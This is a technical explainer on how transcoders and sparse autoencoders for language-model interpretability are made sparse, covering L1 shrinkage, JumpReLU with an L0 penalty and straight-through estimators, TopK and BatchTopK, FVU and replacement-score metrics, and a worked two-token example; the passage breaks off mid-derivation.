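# How transcoders are made sparse: L1 and tanh penalties, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK

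## What a transcoder is and why it must be made sparse

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate an MLP layer of a language model in a form that a person can read. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a small fraction are active at any moment, and each ideally stands for a recognisable feature. Transcoders come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the steps of its internal computation. Researchers use them mainly for circuit analysis, which traces how one feature drives another, through to the model's output.

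### The MLP layer, the transcoder and its relatives

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each block of the model adds to this vector twice. Attention first adds information from earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then adds the result of a computation it does separately at each position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a wide layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream.

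Reading the neurons one at a time often fails to explain this step, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each one fires in many unrelated contexts. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. On this hypothesis, the overlap does little harm because few concepts are present at any one token.

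Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the layer with a wider network of one hidden layer. Write x for the MLP layer's input at a token and y for its output. The transcoder computes

$$z = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad a = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

and training pushes the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖² down. Each hidden unit is a feature (many papers say "latent"). Row i of the encoder matrix W_enc is the direction that feature i detects in the input, and the match between the two gives its pre-activation z_i. The activation function σ turns pre-activations into the values a_i, most of which should be zero. Column i of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that feature i writes, scaled by a_i. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU for σ, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. In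 GPT-2 small they found a feature whose encoder direction matches fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski" most strongly, so it seems to detect Polish and similar surnames.

Transcoders are useful for circuit analysis because the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product. For an earlier feature i and a later feature j at the same token, the effect is i's activation, a_i, times the dot product of i's decoder direction with j's encoder direction. Only a_i depends on the text, so a researcher can study the dot product from the weights alone, without running the model.

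Like a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, an activation function and a decoder, but it reconstructs its own input. An SAE therefore describes what information is present at one point in the model, while a transcoder describes what the MLP layer does with that information. To trace a path from an SAE feature before the layer to one after it, a researcher still has to go through the layer's original neurons. Researchers first developed most sparsity methods for SAEs, then applied them to transcoders, since the two have the same components.

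The transcoder above is a per-layer transcoder (PLT): its features write only to the output of their own layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the reconstruction at layer ℓ adds up contributions from every layer so far:

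$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A model with 36 layers needs 36 decoder matrices for PLTs but 666 for a CLT, one for each pair of source and destination layers. The extra matrices make circuits shorter. On a prompt that asks for a country by analogy (Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what?), Ameisen and colleagues found that PLTs produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the CLT collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. They also warn that if the model really does rebuild the signal layer by layer, the shorter circuit misdescribes it.

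### What sparsity buys

The formulas so far let any number of features be active, so a transcoder can easily fit an MLP layer without being interpretable. For example, if the layer's neurons use ReLU, a transcoder with as many features as the layer has neurons could copy the layer's weights and reach zero error. Its features would then be the same polysemantic neurons the researcher started with.

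Suppose instead that 50 features out of 30,000 are active on a token. The layer's output is now a sum of 50 terms plus a constant, and a person can look up what each of the 50 usually responds to. But with a dictionary (the full set of features) of fixed size, fewer active features generally means a worse reconstruction, and the features don't explain the part of the computation they fail to reconstruct. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, describe this as the basic trade-off of this family of methods: sparser features tend to be easier to interpret, but they leave more of the computation unreconstructed.

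### Two jobs: choosing features and setting magnitudes

Any sparsity mechanism determines which features are active on a token and also affects how large their values are. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction for SAEs in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They objected that, in the usual training method, the penalty meant to control which features are active also affected their magnitudes.

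A small case shows how the jobs get tangled. Say a feature's pre-activation is about 3 when its concept is present and wanders between −0.5 and 0.5 when the concept is absent. ReLU lets the positive half of that noise through, so the feature counts as active on many tokens where it has no business. Training can lower the encoder's bias by 0.5, which clears away the noise but also turns the 3 into 2.5. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use a picture of this kind to argue for a different activation function, JumpReLU:

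$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the threshold θ at 0.5, JumpReLU zeroes the noise and leaves the 3 unchanged. Training adjusts a separate threshold for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on a token and zeroes the rest. It also leaves the surviving values unchanged.

### Penalties and fixed counts

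Something must still determine how many features get through. Paulo and colleagues distinguish methods that put a sparsity penalty into the training loss from methods that impose a sparsity constraint (they also mention an information bottleneck, a minor line of work on SAEs). With a penalty the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a)$$

where S grows as the code becomes less sparse and the coefficient λ sets how much that matters against reconstruction. The L1 penalty takes S to be the sum of the feature values. It presses on magnitudes as well as on the number of active features, and this produces shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of active features. The L0 penalty counts the active features and ignores their size. The tanh penalty lies between them, since it rises with a feature's value and then levels off.

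Fixing the number of active features removes the need for a sparsity penalty. TopK allows k active features on every token. BatchTopK pools all the tokens in a training batch and keeps the largest values among them, so the number of active features averages k per token but can vary from one token to another.

| Mechanism | Activation function | What limits the active features | What the researcher sets |
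|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ReLU | Penalty on summed values | λ |
| L0 | JumpReLU | Penalty on the number active | λ |
| tanh | JumpReLU | Penalty that levels off for large values | λ and a scale for the values |
| TopK | Keep the k largest on each token | The count itself | k |
| BatchTopK | Keep the largest across a batch | The count, on average | Average k |

TopK is an activation function that already includes the sparsity level, but JumpReLU needs a separate penalty to keep a transcoder sparse. JumpReLU's thresholds can take any value, and training on reconstruction error alone would generally favour low ones, because they let more features contribute to the reconstruction. Papers often present JumpReLU and TopK as the same sort of thing, which is misleading because the name "JumpReLU" doesn't identify a training method unless the penalty is also specified.

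Researchers can set the sparsity level before training if they use a fixed count, but not if they use a penalty. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Layer TopK* that the final level can't be predicted from λ, so hitting a target takes repeated training runs, which require a lot of compute for a large CLT. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) built a target into the penalty, using a term that grows with the square of the distance from the desired count. This helps, but training can still miss the target because it also has to reduce the reconstruction error. When Zhuo and colleagues used this penalty with a target of 360 active features per token, training ended at an average of 452.

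### How to measure a transcoder

L0 is the number of non-zero features on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. For a CLT, L0 can be given per layer or summed over all layers, so writers need to state which. The budget of 360 just mentioned is a sum over 36 layers, or ten per layer.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction. It divides the squared error by the error one would make by always guessing the average output ȳ:

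$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|_2^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means a perfect copy, and an FVU of 1 means the copy is no better than the constant guess. FVU can exceed 1. For a CLT, Zhuo and colleagues compute each layer's FVU and average across layers.

FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, though some may affect the rest of the model strongly and others hardly at all. The increase in loss directly measures how the errors affect the model's predictions. Dunefsky and colleagues run the language model on a large body of text and record its cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They then replace the MLP layer with the transcoder, run the model on the same text, and take the difference in loss. Some SAE papers rescale this difference as "loss recovered", where 100% means no increase in loss and 0% means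 the reconstruction does as badly as a vector of zeros.

The two kinds of measure can rank methods differently. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the model's most active neurons on each token. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, this did badly at first, with an FVU above 1. They then trained a single linear map to correct the pruned output. The corrected neurons disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities before and after the replacement. Yet their FVU remained substantially higher. Some of what a transcoder captures to lower its FVU seems to matter little for the model's predictions. Any claim that one sparsity mechanism "reconstructs better" should therefore specify the measure used.

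Replacement score measures how much of a traced circuit runs through readable parts. It is computed from an attribution graph, which researchers build for one prompt at a time. They substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The graph's nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, and the output the researchers want to explain. Because the transcoder's reconstruction is imperfect, the graph also has an error node for each layer and position, which supplies whatever the transcoder missed. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

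To get the score, Zhuo and colleagues, following Ameisen and colleagues, take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix Â. The total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the sum of the entries of B that run from the token embeddings to the output. The remaining influence starts at error nodes, so the score lies between 0 and 1. If the output gets 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from an error node, and that feature gets 80% of its input from the token embeddings and 20% from error, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

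Errors compound along a path, so the replacement score penalizes long circuits heavily. If every node draws 80% of its input from something readable, the readable share is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four. Ameisen and colleagues also report a less strict measure, the completeness score, which is the readable share of each node's immediate input, averaged across nodes and weighted by their importance. For one example prompt, their CLT and PLTs, with ten million features each, had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

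### Why comparisons need matched L0

All of these measures except L0 tend to improve when more features are active. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the original MLP layer, with every neuron in use, has a replacement score of 1.0. That does not make it the best transcoder, so they compare replacement scores at equal L0.

The experiment by Zhuo and colleagues shows how comparing transcoders at different sparsity levels can mislead. Their JumpReLU transcoder had the worst FVU of the four CLTs they compared, 32.2%, against 27.6% for a version of TopK with ten features in every layer. But JumpReLU had the better replacement score, 0.589 against 0.577. It was also using 452 features per token, while TopK used 360. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the larger number of features, which gives influence more feature paths to run through. This is plausible, but their comparison includes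 no JumpReLU model with 360 features per token to test it.

To compare types of transcoder, researchers usually train each one at several sparsity levels and plot error against L0. They can then compare the errors at the same L0, or the number of active features each type needs to reach the same error. The model, data and dictionary size must also match. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% at an L0 of 88 for their largest CLT on an 18-layer model, and 21.7% at an L0 of 235 for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both CLTs use the same sparsity mechanism, but the second has more active features and more error because it imitates a different and more capable model.

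Even a matched average leaves something open, since two transcoders with the same L0 can distribute their active features over tokens quite differently.

### A two-token example

A toy case with two tokens, A and B, and five features shows such differences and can be worked out by hand. Each feature has an ideal magnitude on each token, the value at which the reconstruction would be exact.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
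|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Token B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The decoder directions are orthogonal and of unit length, so errors in different features do not interact. With m_i for the ideal magnitude and a_i for the value the transcoder actually gives, the squared error on a token is

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{5} (m_i - a_i)^2$$

Errors in both jobs can now be measured in the same units. Leaving a feature out gives an error equal to the square of its ideal magnitude, which is 0.36 for feature 2 on token A and 9 for the same feature on token B. Keeping a feature but underestimating it gives an error equal to the square of the shortfall, so estimating a magnitude of 5.0 as 4.5 gives an error of 0.25. Feature 1 accounts for 98% of the summed squares on token A and 58% on token B, so token A is more concentrated.

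The example is simpler than real training in two ways. First, real decoder directions overlap, as they must when there are more features than dimensions, so errors in different features interact. If two directions have a dot product of 0.5 and both features fall short by 1, the squared error is 3, compared with 2 for orthogonal directions. Second, the example supplies the ideal magnitudes, while a real transcoder needs an encoder that can estimate them from the layer's input. This is harder than an SAE's task. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which compares the two on a model built with a known set of features, explains that an SAE trained on the layer's output receives that output as input and only has to find a sparse code for it, whereas a transcoder never receives the output as input and has to learn both when each feature should fire and what it should write.

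## The L1 penalty: the first language-model transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues made their transcoders sparse with an L1 penalty, which gives the training loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, which here is just the sum of the activations because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Two other groups had already suggested training networks of this kind, under the names "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers", but hadn't explored the idea in detail. Later work has moved to other mechanisms. For example, Paulo and colleagues trained their transcoders with TopK, and Ameisen and colleagues used a tanh penalty. The L1 penalty is still the best place to start, because its problems explain much of the later work.

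Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active features, low. Gradient descent, which improves a network by many small adjustments, can't lower this count directly. Moving a feature's value from 3.0 to 2.9 leaves the count unchanged, so the count gives no information about which way to adjust the weights. The same change does lower L1, the sum of the feature values, so Dunefsky and colleagues treat L1 as a differentiable approximation to L0.

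The L1 penalty's gradient is λ for every active feature, whether its value is 0.1 or 5. Training therefore drives features that do little for the reconstruction to zero, but it also shrinks useful features somewhat below the values that would reconstruct the output best.

### The transcoders and the sweep

Dunefsky and colleagues worked with GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters, and two models from the open Pythia family, which have 410 million and 1.4 billion. Each transcoder had 32 times as many features as the model's residual stream has dimensions, or 24,576 features for GPT-2 small and 65,536 for Pythia-1.4B. They trained the transcoders on 60 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and did not use resampling, which revives dead features (those that have stopped activating on the training text). A training run took between half an hour and three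 and a half hours on one GPU.

For one layer of each model, they trained several transcoders and several SAEs with different values of λ. They substituted each one into the model and measured its mean L0 and the model's cross-entropy loss on 3.2 million tokens. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, λ ranged from 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The resulting networks had up to roughly 140 active features per token, and the model's loss stayed between about 3.6 and 3.7 nats (the unit for cross-entropy with natural logarithms).

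That range is narrow because a single MLP layer has little effect on GPT-2 small's overall loss. As a worst case, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the layer's output on every token with its average, which raised the loss by only about a tenth of a nat. A transcoder could therefore fail to reproduce much of what the layer does and still score well on this measure.

In all three models the transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on the MLP layer's output, and the gap seemed to widen as the models grew. However, Dunefsky and colleagues had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs, and they acknowledge that better settings might have put the SAEs ahead.

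The sweep also shows that λ alone is a poor guide to sparsity. Every coefficient used on Pythia-1.4B was smaller than the smallest one used on GPT-2 small. On layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a transcoder with a λ of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ had an L0 of 44.04, while an SAE with a larger λ of 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ had an L0 of 47.85. The penalty competes with the squared error, whose size depends on the activations the network has to reproduce. If the layer's outputs were all twice as large, λ would have to be twice as large to give the same sparsity.

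Finding good settings by trial and error can take many training runs, even on a small model. Dunefsky and colleagues made about 200 runs searching for good settings for a separate set of transcoders covering every layer of GPT-2 small, and none of the results from those runs appeared in the paper.

### Could people read the features?

Dunefsky and colleagues also used the Pythia-410M transcoder and SAE in a blind test of interpretability. They chose this pair because the two were closely matched in sparsity and in loss (3.35 nats with the transcoder, 3.36 with the SAE). This SAE reconstructed the MLP layer's input, so both encoders read the same vectors.

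They drew 50 features at random from each network and shuffled them together. Without knowing which network each feature came from, a rater looked at the excerpts that activated it most strongly and recorded whether they had a recognisable pattern. One feature, for instance, appeared to respond to phrases describing short amounts of time. The rater also marked features as context-free if they seemed to fire on a particular token wherever it appeared, such as "oc" in the middle of a word.

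| | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Context-free, among the interpretable | 6 | 16 |

With 50 features on each side, a difference of 41 to 38 could easily be chance, so the result supports only the claim that transcoder features are about as readable as SAE features. The larger difference in context-free features suggests that the transcoder learned more features that depend on surrounding text, but one pair of networks from one layer is weak evidence for that. Looking only at the strongest activations also has a known weakness, because a feature can show a clear pattern there and still fire more weakly on unrelated text. Because both networks used an L1 penalty, the test can't show whether L1 produces more or less readable features than another mechanism.

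Dunefsky and colleagues also tested whether the features were useful for circuit analysis. In nine case studies on GPT-2 small, they tried to work out what a feature responds to from its connections to earlier features, without reading the text that activated it. They count five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures.

Dunefsky and colleagues also returned to a circuit that other researchers had studied neuron by neuron. To continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small should predict a number above 37, and MLP layer 10 is important for this prediction. They kept either the transcoder features or the neurons that varied most across 100 such prompts, and measured how much more probability the model gave to valid years than to invalid ones. With fewer than 24 units kept, features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which boosted all years about equally,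 made performance drop sharply. Even the complete transcoder fell short of the original layer, so the L1 penalty produced compact and fairly readable descriptions that missed some of the computation.

### Why active features come out too small

The missing part has several causes, and one of them follows directly from the form of the penalty. Take a single feature whose ideal magnitude on a token is m, and suppose its decoder direction has unit length and overlaps with no other. Training chooses the value a, which can't be negative, to minimise

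$$(m - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The derivative with respect to a is −2(m − a) + λ. Setting it to zero gives a = m − λ/2. If m is smaller than λ/2 this would be negative, and the best available value is zero. Both cases fit in one formula:

$$a = \max\left(m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

λ therefore does two things at once. It sets a cut-off, because features with an ideal magnitude below λ/2 stay off, and it takes λ/2 away from every feature that passes. This is shrinkage. A researcher who raises λ to get rid of more weak features also makes the strong ones less accurate.

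In the two-token example, λ = 1.4 puts the cut-off at 0.7 and gives these values:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A, ideal | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Token A, with L1 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token B, ideal | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Token B, with L1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Four features stay active, one on token A and three on token B, for an average L0 of 2. The features left out add an error of 0.46 on token A and 0.53 on token B, or 0.99 in total. Each active feature is 0.7 too small, which adds another 4 × 0.7² = 1.96. Shrinkage therefore accounts for two thirds of the total error of 2.95, and without it the same four features would give an error of 0.99.

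With four active features, the error is lowest at λ = 1.4. Below 1.4 a fifth feature becomes active, and above 1.4 the shrinkage gets worse. At λ = 2.8, for example, the same four features are active, but each is 1.4 too small and the total error is 8.83.

Shrinkage subtracts the same amount from every feature, so it distorts weak features most. Feature 1 on token A loses 14% of its value, and feature 3 on token B loses 47%. This affects circuit analysis because the direct effect of one feature on another is proportional to the first feature's value. In an attribution graph, the part that shrinkage removes would appear under the error nodes, and a moderately active feature would look much less important than it is.

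A real transcoder has overlapping decoder directions and an encoder that can only estimate the ideal magnitudes, but a version of the result still holds. Changing a feature's encoder bias moves its value up or down by the same amount on all the tokens where it is active. At a minimum of the loss, such a change can't help, and this requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,d_i \cdot (y - \hat{y}) \;\middle|\; a_i > 0\,\right] = \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

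where d_i is the decoder vector of feature i. Whenever a feature is active, then, the reconstruction error still contains some of that feature's own direction on average. For a feature that overlaps with no other, this leftover is the shortfall in its value. If two features with a dot product of 0.5 always fire together, each one's shortfall also shows up partly along the other's direction, and the equation holds when each is λ/3 too small.

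A published coefficient such as 10⁻⁴ can't go directly into these formulas, because its effect depends on how the training code scales the squared error. If the code averages the error over 768 output dimensions instead of summing it, the same coefficient is 768 times as strong. The derivation shows the direction of the bias, but one has to measure its size.

### Small activations and long decoder vectors

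The formula for shrinkage assumed decoder vectors of unit length. If their length isn't fixed, training can lower the L1 penalty without changing the transcoder's output. For example, dividing a feature's encoder weights and bias by 10 reduces its value on every token to a tenth, and multiplying its decoder vector by 10 keeps its contribution to the output the same. The reconstruction error doesn't change, but the penalty on that feature drops by 90%.

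Training can keep lowering the loss by making the decoder vectors longer, so the loss has no minimum at any finite length. In practice, this weakens the effect of λ. If a decoder vector has length c, the penalty per unit of contribution to the output is λ/c, and the cut-off falls from λ/2 to λ/(2c). With λ = 1.4 and decoder vectors of length 10, the cut-off in the two-token example is 0.07. Nine features are then active across the two tokens instead of four, and these are all the features with a nonzero ideal magnitude. Values also stop being comparable between features, since 0.5 might mean a large contribution from one feature and a tiny one from another.

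Researchers encountered this problem with SAEs and found two solutions. One is to keep every decoder vector at unit length. AI Safety Foundation's *Linear layer with unit norm weights*, a documentation page for an SAE library, explains that the code removes the part of the gradient that would change a decoder vector's length before each training step. After the step, it rescales the vectors to length one, because optimisers that use momentum, such as Adam, don't follow the gradient exactly and would let the lengths drift.

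The other cure appears in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, where an earlier recipe had used unit-length vectors. It lets the vectors have any length and weights each feature's value by the length of its decoder vector:

$$\lambda \sum_i a_i\, \|d_i\|_2$$

Making the value ten times smaller and the vector ten times longer now leaves the penalty unchanged. Both fixes also work for transcoders, but Dunefsky and colleagues do not say whether they used either one.

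Both fixes guarantee shrinkage, because they make the penalty act on a feature's actual contribution to the output, and the penalty then shortens each contribution by λ/2.

### Measuring shrinkage

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on OpenAI's language models. They ran the encoder to find which features were active on a token, and kept that set and the decoder fixed. Then they searched for the non-negative feature values that gave the lowest reconstruction error. If the encoder's values were right on average, the search should not consistently raise or lower them.

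In SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the search raised the values on average, as one would expect if the penalty had made them too small. In SAEs trained with TopK, which needs no penalty, the changes were smaller and had no upward bias. Refitting the values improved reconstruction in both kinds of SAE and lowered the language model's loss when the researchers substituted the reconstruction into the model.

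In the two-token example, refitting would cut the error from 2.95 to 0.99, the lowest possible with those four features. In the real SAEs, refitting closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK, so shrinkage can't be the whole reason L1 did worse. The rest of the gap presumably comes from which features were active or from the decoder directions each kind of training had learned, since refitting changed neither.

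These measurements concern SAEs, and Dunefsky and colleagues report nothing comparable for their transcoders. Their case studies do contain some indirect evidence. One feature in GPT-2 small fires on semicolons in academic citations, and its value on a test prompt was 12.5. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the value fell to 4.9. Shrinkage accumulated over several layers could cause this drop, but so could the loss of features the transcoders had failed to learn.

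Such numbers are hard to interpret, as a second feature, which responds to "caught" as a participle, shows. With transcoders in the earlier layers, its value fell from 20.0 to 16.5 on "He was caught" but rose from 0.8 to 9.0 on "He caught the ball". Dunefsky and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the transcoders were missing a nuance of the feature's behaviour, but it could also happen if the transcoders underestimated features that normally suppress this one. Gao and colleagues' procedure would give a clearer answer. It needs only a trained decoder, a set of active features and a target, which for a transcoder would be the MLP layer's output.

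### Choosing features after training

If a strong penalty damages the values, one option is to train with a weak penalty and remove the surplus features afterwards. Gao and colleagues tried this on SAEs by replacing ReLU after training with either TopK or a fixed threshold below which every value becomes zero. They found that this sometimes worked better than training with a stronger L1 penalty that gave about the same number of active features. They credit Nanda and others with finding the same thing independently.

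The two-token example shows why. With λ = 0.4, seven features are active and each is only 0.2 too small. A threshold of 1.0 at test time then removes three and leaves the same four that λ = 1.4 selected. The total error is 1.15 (0.99 from the features left out and 4 × 0.04 from shrinkage), compared with 2.95 for λ = 1.4.

In this example, the stronger penalty adds error without improving the choice of features. L1 subtracts the same amount from every active feature, so their order stays the same, and the four largest values under a weak penalty are also the four largest under a strong one. Choosing the features requires only that order, so a threshold can do it without changing the values that pass. A penalty strong enough to make the choice by itself also reduces those values.

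The penalty is still useful during training. The decoder directions in the example are given in advance, but a real network has to learn them, and the penalty pushes it towards directions that let a few large values produce most of the output. If the penalty is too weak, the network may learn to build its output from many small values, and a threshold applied afterwards would remove values that the output depends on. That may be why Gao and colleagues saw the benefit only sometimes. They also found that, for SAEs trained with ReLU, it made no difference whether TopK or a threshold was applied at test time.

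Wright and Sharkey also tried to repair the values directly. As Gao and colleagues describe it, they trained an SAE with L1 and then fine-tuned one scaling factor per feature. Multiplying by a fixed factor can't exactly undo a subtraction, but it can come close. Feature 1 in the example has the values 4.3 and 3.3 where it should have 5.0 and 4.0, and a factor of 1.18 brings them to about 5.08 and 3.90. With suitable factors for the other two features, the total error falls from 2.95 to 1.01.

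Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced Gated SAEs, in which one part of the encoder determines which features are active and another estimates their values. The network can therefore turn weak features off without shrinking strong ones. Gao and colleagues compared SAEs with 32,768 features each and found that Gated SAEs gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and about the same trade-off as TopK SAEs.

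## JumpReLU with an L0 penalty: Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Gated SAEs separate choosing which features are active from estimating their magnitudes, but they need extra encoder parameters and an extra loss term. JumpReLU achieves the same separation with one threshold per feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a Gated SAE whose two encoder parts share their weights is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, and that only the training differs. They train JumpReLU SAEs by penalising L0 directly. Google DeepMind has since published two large collections of JumpReLU networks, Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, and both include transcoders.

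### A penalty on the count

Write H for the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. With a learned threshold θ_i for each feature, JumpReLU becomes

$$a_i = z_i\, H(z_i - \theta_i)$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(z_i - \theta_i)$$

The sum counts the active features, so it equals L0. Every active feature adds λ to the loss, whether its value is 1.5 or 5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues developed this loss for SAEs. For a transcoder, only the target changes, and the derivation below still applies.

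In the two-token example, keeping a feature with ideal magnitude m removes an error of m² and adds a penalty of λ, so it is worthwhile only if m is larger than √λ. With λ = 1 the cut-off is 1, and four features stay active: feature 1 on token A (5.0) and features 1, 2 and 3 on token B (4.0, 3.0 and 1.5). They keep their full values, because reducing a value would increase the error without changing the count. The total error is 0.99, all from the features left out. The L1 penalty selected the same four features but had an error of 2.95.

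Counting features also removes the problem of long decoder vectors. If training makes a feature's pre-activation and threshold ten times smaller and its decoder vector ten times longer, the count stays the same and the loss doesn't improve. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still kept the decoder vectors at unit length, but later found that dropping this constraint made no difference to the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

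### Why the threshold has no usable gradient

Suppose a feature's threshold θ is 1 and its pre-activations in a small batch are 0.4, 0.7, 1.5 and 3. Raising θ to 1.01 changes nothing, since the same two values still pass through unchanged. The loss is constant for any threshold between 0.7 and 1.5, so its derivative there is zero. At 1.5 the loss jumps and has no derivative. This applies to both terms of the loss, because θ appears only inside the step function. An optimiser following the ordinary gradient would therefore leave every threshold at its initial value.

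The expected loss over all text, by contrast, changes smoothly with the threshold θ. Across billions of tokens, a feature's pre-activations fill a continuous range, so even a tiny rise in θ turns the feature off on some tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the gradient of this expected loss to train the thresholds.

To find that gradient, raise θ_i by a small amount δ. This affects only the tokens whose pre-activation lies between θ_i and θ_i + δ. If p_i is the probability density of the pre-activation, these tokens make up a fraction p_i(θ_i)δ of the total. On each of them the penalty falls by λ, but the error changes too. Let r be the part of the target that the bias and all the other features leave unexplained. Feature i was contributing θ_i d_i, where d_i is its decoder vector, so turning it off raises the squared error by

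$$G_i = \|r\|^2 - \|r - \theta_i d_i\|^2 = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot r - \theta_i^2 \|d_i\|^2$$

Averaging over the affected tokens and dividing by δ gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G_i \mid z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

If features that barely pass the threshold reduce the error by more than λ, the gradient is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold; if they reduce it by less, the threshold rises. The threshold settles where the average reduction is exactly λ. In the two-token example, the encoder outputs each magnitude exactly, so d_i · r equals θ_i at the threshold, G_i is θ_i², and the threshold settles at √λ as before.

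Each feature needs its own threshold because a real encoder makes mistakes. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is 1.5 on some group of tokens, but the ideal magnitude is 1.5 on only half of them and zero on the rest, where its concept is absent. The average of d_i · r is 0.75, so the average gain from keeping the feature is 2 × 1.5 × 0.75 − 1.5² = 0. This feature needs a threshold above 1.5, where its pre-activations are more reliable, while a feature with a cleaner signal can have a lower threshold.

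### The straight-through estimator

The formula for the gradient contains a density and an average at the exact point z_i = θ_i, but a batch will almost never contain a token at that point. Kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method, uses nearby tokens instead. It estimates the density by counting the samples in a small window around the point and dividing by the total number of samples and the width of the window. The kernel K sets how much weight each sample gets, and the bandwidth ε sets the window's width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a rectangular kernel, with K(u) = 1 when u is between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere, so the window is ε wide. Triangular and Gaussian kernels gave them similar results.

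Training software computes gradients by multiplying derivatives backwards through the network. To make it produce the kernel estimate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the two unusable derivatives with substitutes. With u for the distance from the threshold, measured in bandwidths, these are

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta} \to -\frac{K(u)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta} \to -\frac{\theta\,K(u)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}$$

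This is a straight-through estimator (STE), a substitute gradient for a function whose true gradient is zero or undefined. The network still computes its output with the real jump, but the gradient calculation replaces the jump with a steep ramp of width ε. The ramp is as high as the jump it replaces, which is 1 for the count and θ for the feature's value.

The derivative of the squared error with respect to a_i is −2d_i · (y − ŷ). Multiplying this by the substitute derivative of JumpReLU, adding the penalty's part and averaging over a batch of N tokens gives

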